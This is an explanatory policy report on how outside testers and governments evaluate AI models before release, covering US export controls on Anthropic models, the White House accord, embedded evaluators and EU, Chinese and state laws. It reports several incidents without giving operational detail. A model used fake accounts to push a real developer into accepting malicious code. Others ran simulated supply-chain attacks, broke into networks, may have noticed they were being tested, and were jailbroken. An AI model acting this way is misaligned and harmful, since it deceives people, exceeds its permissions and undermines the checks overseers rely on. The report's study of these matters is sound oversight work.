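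Testers often have little time. METR, a private non-profit evaluator, had 10 working days of access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's launch on 1 September 2026 (METR 2026). It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could then review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. Anthropic published the summary in its system card, the report that accompanies a new model, and cited METR's findings as consistent with Anthropic's view that the model posed little risk of speeding up AI research.

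The government institutes publish their own reports, usually after the model is on sale. Their joint report on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared 28 days after its release in October 2024, and their report on OpenAI's o1 appeared 13 days after its release that December. Developers could read the results earlier, but customers and legislators saw them too late to argue for a delay.

CAISI has published full reports on only a few of its evaluations. The unpublished findings may have changed several models or none.

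### Findings and responses

The table lists the main tests for which the public record gives a finding.

| Model, tester and year | Finding | Timing | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both institutes, 2024 | Public jailbreaks usually beat its built-in safeguards | Tested before release | None reported |
| OpenAI o1, both institutes, 2024 | Solved 45% of 40 hacking exercises, against 35% for the best earlier model | Tested before release | None reported |
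| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both institutes, 2025 | A jailbreak that worked on almost any forbidden request | Tested before release | Anthropic redesigned the safeguards |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, UK AISI, 2025 | More than a dozen reports of weaknesses in safeguards against biological misuse | Before and after release | OpenAI fixed flaws and retrained classifiers |
| ChatGPT Agent, CAISI, 2025 | Two flaws that could let an attacker take over a user's session | After release | OpenAI fixed them within one working day |
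| DeepSeek models, CAISI, 2025 | The most secure one obeyed 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for US models | After release | None reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI, 2026 | Took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts | Published after a limited release | Anthropic had already restricted access |
| GPT-5.5, UK AISI, 2026 | A jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request tested | Tested before release | OpenAI changed the safeguards |
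| Claude Mythos 5, UK AISI, 2026 | Pressed a real software developer to accept malicious code | Disclosed after release | Anthropic raised a risk rating, citing several incidents |
| GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI, September 2026 | Attacked simulated software projects in 29.2% of runs | Unclear | None reported |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, UK AISI, December 2026 | Broke into a hardened network in every completed run | Published after release | None reported |

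Four of the eleven led to a documented change in the product, and all four concerned a flaw in safeguards or security. None is known to have delayed a release.

The work on safeguards is the best evidence that advisory findings can matter. Anthropic said that one jailbreak led it to restructure its defences rather than only block that trick. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent combined ordinary software flaws with a method of hijacking the AI, and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI's engineers had at first thought the software flaws were useless to an attacker. These accounts come largely from the companies, which have an interest in appearing cooperative, but they describe specific faults and repairs.

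The developers also had their own reasons to make these repairs. They want government testers to find jailbreaks before criminals do, and a fix costs much less than a postponed launch. Recipients of NTSB recommendations probably also accept the inexpensive ones more readily. Even when a developer makes a repair, the tester may not find out whether it worked. AISI's experts needed six hours to find the GPT-5.5 jailbreak. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration error in the version it sent back prevented AISI from checking the final safeguards.

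A finding that a model is good at hacking is harder to act on. GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks such skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. If so, a developer cannot easily remove them without making the model worse at the work customers pay for. It can restrict who uses the model, strengthen the safeguards or delay the release, but a delay gives competitors time to catch up.

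One good example is AISI's report of 1 December 2026 on Zero Energy, a simulated network that its experts had spent five months building with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency. They followed good security practice, left no deliberate way in and expected the network to withstand attacks for some time. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, once in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI acknowledged that a setup error had given the models some extra access at the start.

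Both Astra models were already on sale when AISI published these results. The first official advice was for potential victims. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. AISI may have told OpenAI about the results earlier, but there is no public sign that the results changed either release.

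Based on its own tests, OpenAI had already said in August, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, that it could not rule out that the model had "Critical" cyber ability, the highest level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. In response, the company tested its safeguards more heavily and, it reported, made the model refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considered risky. AISI later wrote that the Zero Energy result supported the "Critical" rating, so the result mainly confirmed what OpenAI had suspected months before.

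### An evaluation that reached a real developer

In August 2026, AISI disclosed that during one of its cyber tests, models had acted deceptively towards people outside the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 created fake accounts and used them to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. AISI had deliberately switched off the classifiers and given the model internet access, so the model had not escaped. AISI wrote that it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It notified GitHub, the software-sharing site involved.

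AISI then studied the same behaviour in simulations. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports that the model invented identities and pushed malicious code into imitation software projects in 29.2% of the simulations, without touching any real systems. In October, AISI and Anthropic both judged Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. One explanation is improved training. The other is that the newer models had detected that they were being tested, in which case some of the tests would have missed bad behaviour.

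The incident may also have affected Anthropic's view of its own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" rather than "very low". It attributes the change, which Anthropic had already discussed in an August risk report, to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cyber evaluations. AISI's disclosure was one of several, and Anthropic had also reported cases from its own tests. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 despite the higher rating.

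### Releases that developers delayed themselves

Developers sometimes hold models back. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 because of safety concerns. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the company was "pacing our progress" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He said OpenAI needed to be able to make "very confident safety cases". Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 was also its own decision.

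No government finding appears to have played a part in either case. AISI published results on simulated software attacks one day after OpenAI stopped the rollout, but those results were for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. Institutes share results with developers privately, so an unpublished warning could have contributed, and a company might prefer to present a delay as its own decision. On the public evidence, though, the tests that stop releases are those developers run themselves, on models they know better than any outside tester does.

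That should not be surprising, because a company's staff can test a model for months before an institute receives it. But the delays then depend on the same managers who want to launch the model. Nobody outside the company can count how often it released a model despite concerns from its own tests.

### How access can shrink

A developer that submits a model late, or not at all, breaks no law. Google told *Time* in summer 2025 that it had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to UK AISI only after releasing it that March. Sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises, but they had little power to do more.

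Anthropic had always included UK AISI in its pre-release testing until Mythos 5.1, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It gave similar American organisations access to that model. Pressure from the US government explains AISI's exclusion better than revenge for its disclosure about Mythos 5 weeks earlier. The US had briefly barred foreigners from using two earlier Anthropic models in June, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5.1. Still, an institute that depends on invitations from developers has reason to worry about embarrassing them.

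Later in September, it became public that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them, as *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports. An official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official's reason for the US going first was "Because they’re American companies". The US already had its own voluntary review under Executive Order 14409. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, though Stan names only Mythos 5.1.

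The request had no more legal force than the agreements with AISI, yet Anthropic seems to have complied. A company risks little by ignoring a foreign institute, but its own government can restrict its exports and could also become a customer. An agreement to share models with an institute therefore lasts only as long as no more powerful party objects.

*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the administration had reversed its position and that American developers could again give Britain early access. AISI's work on the Astra models shows that it had kept some access to OpenAI's models. But for several weeks, a US decision in which Britain had no vote determined what AISI could test before release.

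### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The two-page document is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that it expects from companies that train and deploy frontier models:

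1. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevents them from breaking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the problems are fixed.

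The accord gives outsiders a more regular role than the Seoul promises did, and it names a group of directors who must deal with what the outsiders find. But the outsiders assess the company's controls, not whether a particular model is safe to release. A board committee could hold a model back after a bad report. If it chose not to, the government would have no new legal power to overrule it.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing, or had promised to do, some of what the accord calls for. They also quote Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to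 the race between developers would reduce the risks.

The accord might still lead to stronger oversight. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that, according to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law, and that Trump was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety. Companies that have already hired auditors would also find it harder to argue that a legal requirement to hire them was impractical.

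### Outside assessors inside the companies

Some evaluators think that testing a finished model just before release is too late, whether or not the results are binding. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's AI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do damage inside the company before launch, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. And many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model, which a tester cannot see from outside. Apollo does external testing, so it benefits if companies agree, but the Hugging Face case supports its argument.

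Anthropic went furthest in response. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. The six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, notes that the company cannot veto their published conclusions. It can, however, require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

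The team's first report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), showed how much this exception can cover. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removals, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

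Redaction had been a much smaller problem earlier in the year, when METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The subjects differed, so the comparison is rough. Still, evaluators who see more of a company's secrets will probably have to leave more out, and readers must then trust their judgement. That is a lot to ask when, as METR wrote, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

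OpenAI's version is narrower. In September, Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first agreements, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor has a defined task, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays to publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the programme much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, which asks for less than Altman had promised.

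The assessors negotiated some protection. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should learn what it could not examine. Its team of six will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own safety training or human control, including when OpenAI's staff use the models internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

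The announced terms let these assessors investigate and publish, but not stop a release. Their advantage over a government institute is that they can object while a model is still in training and comparatively easy to change. In-house biologists under NEPA had the same advantage, but their managers also feared a lawsuit if they ignored the biologists' objections. If Apollo's four months began with the announcement, they will end in mid-March 2027, and its reports may show whether OpenAI changed anything while the team was there.

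## The US intervention in AI model releases in summer 2026

The US government's testing agreements give it no power to stop a release, but it can use other laws. On 2 June 2026 President Trump set up a voluntary review of frontier models. Ten days later his Commerce Department placed two Anthropic models under export controls, which normally restrict the sale of goods and technology abroad. Anthropic took both models offline worldwide. OpenAI then limited the launch of its new model because officials asked it to.

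### The executive order

The review in Executive Order 14409 covers only the ability of AI models to attack computer systems. Security officials measure this ability with a classified benchmark, and a model above their threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that a developer might not know in advance whether its model met the threshold. Under the text in the Federal Register, developers can ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days. They can also help choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that receive the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public launch may be later still.

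The order sets no pass or fail result. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so the findings are advisory. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the President could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute anyway.

But section 5, a standard clause in executive orders, leaves the existing legal powers of government agencies untouched, including the power to control exports.

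### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 days before the Commerce Department acted. Both had strong cyber abilities, and Anthropic presented Fable as the safer version for general use. On the evening of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply.

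Exporters usually find out whether they need a licence by checking their product and customer against published rules. In an "is-informed" letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something the published rules would otherwise allow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concerned particular customers, whereas the Anthropic directive covered every foreigner in the world.

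Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The restriction was an odd response to concerns about hackers, because the letter alone would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while cutting off a Canadian bank.

The worry was about Fable's safeguards. Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic, had got the model to identify software flaws that the safeguards might have been expected to keep it from finding, and had told senior officials. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter did not describe the security concern in any detail. It also said that the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide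 range of forbidden help. Fable had therefore been through the usual kind of voluntary testing, and the finding that led to its withdrawal came from a business partner after release.

### Eighteen days of controls

Lutnick relaxed the controls on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations, which Anthropic described as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline, although it was supposed to be the safer model, perhaps because officials could vet a short list of Mythos customers but not the general public.

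On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Anthropic added classifiers to block more cybersecurity tasks and warned that an older model would handle some ordinary coding and debugging requests for a while. Anthropic also promised the government access to future models and safeguards before release, information about jailbreaks and misuse, and resources for joint research. Neither side explained which of these steps had satisfied officials.

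The new classifiers resemble fixes that developers had already made, without withdrawing a product, after private reports from CAISI and UK AISI. The promise of early access to safeguards went further, but Anthropic had been giving CAISI early access to its models since 2024. It is therefore hard to say how much safety the government gained by using its legal power instead of asking for these changes.

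### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the launch with Lutnick two days earlier, and that the company instead offered the model to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it was limiting the launch at the government's request and did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". Altman called the change "bad news" in a post on X.

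CAISI evaluated GPT-5.6 during the limited launch, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions, according to Quartz (2026). The administration cleared a wider launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day, 13 days later than planned.

OpenAI had its own reasons for caution. It had rated Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, below the "Critical" level for cyber ability, but acknowledged that benchmarks could not cover every way people might use it. Still, Altman's post shows that the company would have launched openly if the government had not asked for a delay. This is the clearest known case of the US government delaying a release without a legal order. But officials made the request before CAISI had finished its work, so the delay did not result from a CAISI finding.

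### A framework that few people have read

The order required officials to work out the details of the voluntary review by 1 August. A White House official said they had met the deadline, and on 4 August the White House went over the result with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

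The White House did not publish the framework, so outsiders know it mainly from people who attended briefings. According to attendees cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer does not release, that have "state-of-the-art" abilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several offices take part in the review, and the government keeps the models in high-security environments and logs who uses them. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release. UK AISI, by contrast, usually runs its cyber tests on versions without classifiers.

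The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer could therefore avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, although nobody could then recall the model. Few companies would give away a leading model to escape a 30-day review, but those that already publish their weights will not have to submit anything.

More than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that they argued secrecy helps the biggest developers, because officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the briefings. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished, as did Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October. There is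 no sign that the White House has published it since.

Officials have reason to classify the hacking tests. If they published them, developers could train their models to get a particular score, and foreign governments could learn which attacks worry the United States most. These risks don't justify hiding who must decide, how long they have, or what a company can do if it disagrees.

### Whether the danger was real

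An official told Politico that the export controls on Anthropic were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, supported the controls but thought the problem "should be easily resolved".

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, answered questions about the letter at a House hearing in July. He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he said assessing models was CAISI's job. No public version of the evaluation appears to exist.

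Anthropic said that the demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that new releases would practically stop if the government applied the same standard to everyone. Anthropic had an interest in making its product available again, but people with less at stake agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, examined an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models. He said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw any factual basis for the action. Nearly 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls.

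The government's position could still be reasonable if officials cared less about the flaws in the demonstration than about what it implied. A method that gets past the safeguards once might be improved until it unlocks Fable's full abilities, even if the first results are trivial. Anthropic replied that no known safeguard is perfect and that it also monitors users to catch misuse early. The critics have the better case on the public evidence, because some of them examined the research and explained what they found, but the government may have known something it could not disclose.

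Some observers suspected that the government was retaliating against Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a national security risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over the use of AI in war, and Anthropic had sued. OpenAI's limited launch suggests that officials were worried about the cyber abilities of AI models in general, and not only about punishing Anthropic. But OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties, so the comparison does not rule out retaliation.

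### Whether the order was legal

The letter cited two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. The first, in a 2018 statute, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

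Both provisions apply only to exports. When somebody in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the answer crosses the border but the model stays on a server. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Mayer Brown adds that a bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which implies that BIS did not already have it. The second provision also covers only a short list of countries, but the letter applied it to foreigners everywhere.

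Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is skeptical of one reply the department might make, that access to a model can be as good as having it because a rival can train its own model on the answers. Export rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude finished software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. By the same reasoning, access to a model probably should not count as an export just because someone could copy the model from its answers.

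Law professor Alan Rozenshtein was more favourable to the government, calling its legal authority "plausible" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). One possible argument is that some of a model's answers are controlled technology, for example if they contain the information needed to build a restricted item. But he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, which restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

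A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never decide the question.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were choosing company by company who could use new models, with "No law. No process. No oversight." The claim that there was no law is too strong in Anthropic's case, because the department cited one, though its application was doubtful. The claim fits OpenAI's case better, because the company described a request rather than a legal order.

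### Safeguards that an approval law would provide

Kessler told the House committee that an is-informed letter does not need the interagency review that an ordinary licence application gets from the State, Defense and Energy departments. He saw nothing irregular in this. The procedure may well be adequate when BIS wants to stop one shipment of chips, but it includes too little review for withdrawing a product that, according to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people could use.

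Drug approval shows what companies can expect from a regulator that Congress has designed to say no:

| Safeguard | Drug approval | June controls on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Every company with a new drug | One company, for two named models |
| Standard | Published; the drug must be safe and effective | No technical threshold |
| Reasons for refusal | A written list of what is wrong | No details of the security concern |
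| Time limit | 180 days in the statute, though the FDA may take longer | None; "until further notice" |
| Way back to market | More evidence and a new application | A licence application, or negotiation with officials |
| Appeal | A hearing, then a federal appeals court | Narrow grounds for a lawsuit |

Companies have narrow grounds to sue because the 2018 export control statute exempts the department's decisions from the general law under which courts review federal agencies. They can still argue that the department exceeded its powers, but not simply that its decision was unreasonable.

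Drug law also covers emergencies, though defenders of the June letter could call the comparison unfair because the department faced one and the FDA normally decides before a drug goes on sale. The Health Secretary can suspend an approved drug immediately if it is an imminent hazard to public health, but must then promptly notify the company and offer it an expedited hearing, and may not delegate the decision. The government used this power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. The government can therefore act within hours and still owe the company an explanation soon afterwards.

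An approval law would have given Anthropic a standard to argue about, though it would not have removed politics from the decision, as the reported White House pressure over flavoured e-cigarettes shows. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent, fair and clear statute, and bills in Congress would create such a power.

The department also lacked milder options or did not use them. Martijn Rasser argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that the government relies on emergency controls and private pressure because it has no standard process for evaluating a security concern and no proportionate remedies. The government could, for example, have ordered Anthropic to block more cyber requests within a week while keeping the model online. Anthropic made roughly that change after 18 days.

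### Advice from a government that can do more than advise

By July it was misleading to call the American review simply voluntary. At the House hearing, a Democratic congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's procedure. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both concluded that the country now had a licensing system in practice.

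European data protection authorities had a similar effect on Facebook, Google and Meta, which held back products without being ordered to. But those companies could read the Regulation that the authorities would enforce. An American AI developer does not know what level of cyber ability, or how serious a jailbreak, would lead to another letter. The safest response is to keep officials content by submitting models early, answering calls quickly and agreeing to requests. Some of this is good for safety, but it gives developers much less reason to improve on any particular test, because good test results did not protect Fable 5.

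Fear of an order may also make companies less open. A developer that reports a weakness in its own safeguards could now lose weeks of sales, and a partner in Amazon's position may hesitate to report one for the same reason. Nobody has measured whether companies have become less open, and Anthropic promised in June to share more about jailbreaks.

The risk is greater because CAISI and BIS belong to the same department, so the Secretary who oversees the voluntary tests also signed the letter that took Anthropic's models off the market. Developers therefore have a strong reason to take CAISI's advice seriously, and a reason to be careful about what they show it. The NTSB, by contrast, is independent of the department that regulates transport.

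## Laws and bills that make AI evaluations binding

The Commerce Department used export law to take Fable 5 off the market because no federal statute covers the release of AI models. China, the European Union and several US states have passed laws that do, and members of Congress have proposed more. The table lists the main schemes, roughly from least to most constraining.

| Law or proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a release | If the review is late | Appeal |
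|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | The developer | Nobody | There is no official review | Courts, over fines |
| OpenAI's proposal for a federal law | CAISI | Nobody | The developer may release | No ban to appeal |
| FRONTIER Act, a House bill (July 2026 text) | A licensed private verifier | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Releases do not wait for reviews | Hearing, then a federal court |
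| EU AI Act | The developer, though the Commission can run its own tests | The Commission, usually after release | The model stays on sale | EU courts |
| Draft by three US senators | Undecided | The government | Not known | Federal court |
| China's rules | The developer, then the regulator | The regulator | The service cannot launch | No special procedure |

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026.

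### Approval before release in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in effect since August 2023, require a security assessment before a company offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes almost any public chatbot. The developer, or a firm it hires, tests the model first. The provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, then checks the results and puts its own questions to the model, and the national office decides whether to accept the company's filing. The company cannot launch without that acceptance, so the system amounts to affirmative approval, although officially the company only "files" its model.

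Unlike most AI evaluators, the Chinese regulator sets pass marks. Under a technical standard of February 2024, the developer draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones, so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse everything. Pass marks are easier to set for this test because it mostly checks what a chatbot says, and a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The first risk on the standard's list is content that violates "core socialist values".

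The regulator counted 302 registered services at the end of 2024 and more than 700 a year later, but it doesn't publish how many it refused or how many companies gave up on registering.

There is little evidence on delay. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to everyone only on 31 August, but the rules were not yet in force for most of that time. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of a Chinese developer whose model had failed its first review for reasons that were not very clear. The company passed the second time, and the process took months. Leading Chinese developers have since released new models every few months, so review may mainly delay a company's first service.

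The Measures do not cover models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad, so those models never need approval.

### Recall in the European Union

The EU AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that could pose a "systemic risk", by default those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must notify the European Commission, test their models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, but they do not have to wait for permission to release a model.

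The Commission's AI Office can also evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this if the developer's documents do not show whether the developer has complied with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from a panel of scientists. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A developer that disobeys, or refuses access for the evaluation, faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the decision in the EU courts.

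These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. They are the nearest existing equivalent to what the Commerce Department did to Fable 5, but they come with a published legal standard. The Commission bears the burden of proof, and the model normally stays on sale while officials gather evidence. Most leading US developers have signed a code of practice under which they send the AI Office a report on each new high-risk model around its launch. The office can object, but developers do not need its approval to launch.

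Britain has not given its testers comparable power. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models, but its government had not introduced a bill by December 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first.

### What California and New York left out

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and decide whether to release a model. Developers must also publish a report on each new model when they release it and tell the state about serious incidents, but the state does not test the models.

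*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safeguards, because they have much of the expertise, while giving government the means to check their claims. The case for starting with disclosure is that early rules might lock in bad policies because AI changes so quickly, but waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. A disclosure law at least produces evidence for later rules.

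SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a developer's framework says it will not release a model that can take over a company network, releasing such a model would break the law, and the developer could be fined up to $1 million per violation. The companies that made promises in Seoul faced no such penalty for breaking them. But under SB 53, each developer writes its own framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes a justification within 30 days.

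New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. The amended version, which takes effect in January 2027, replaces the prohibition with requirements for disclosure and incident reports. In 2024, California's legislature had passed a bill with a similar prohibition, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models although smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

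Even the original New York bar would have left the first judgement to the developer. No official would have examined the model before release, so the state would probably have enforced the rule only after something had gone wrong.

### Compulsory tests without a veto

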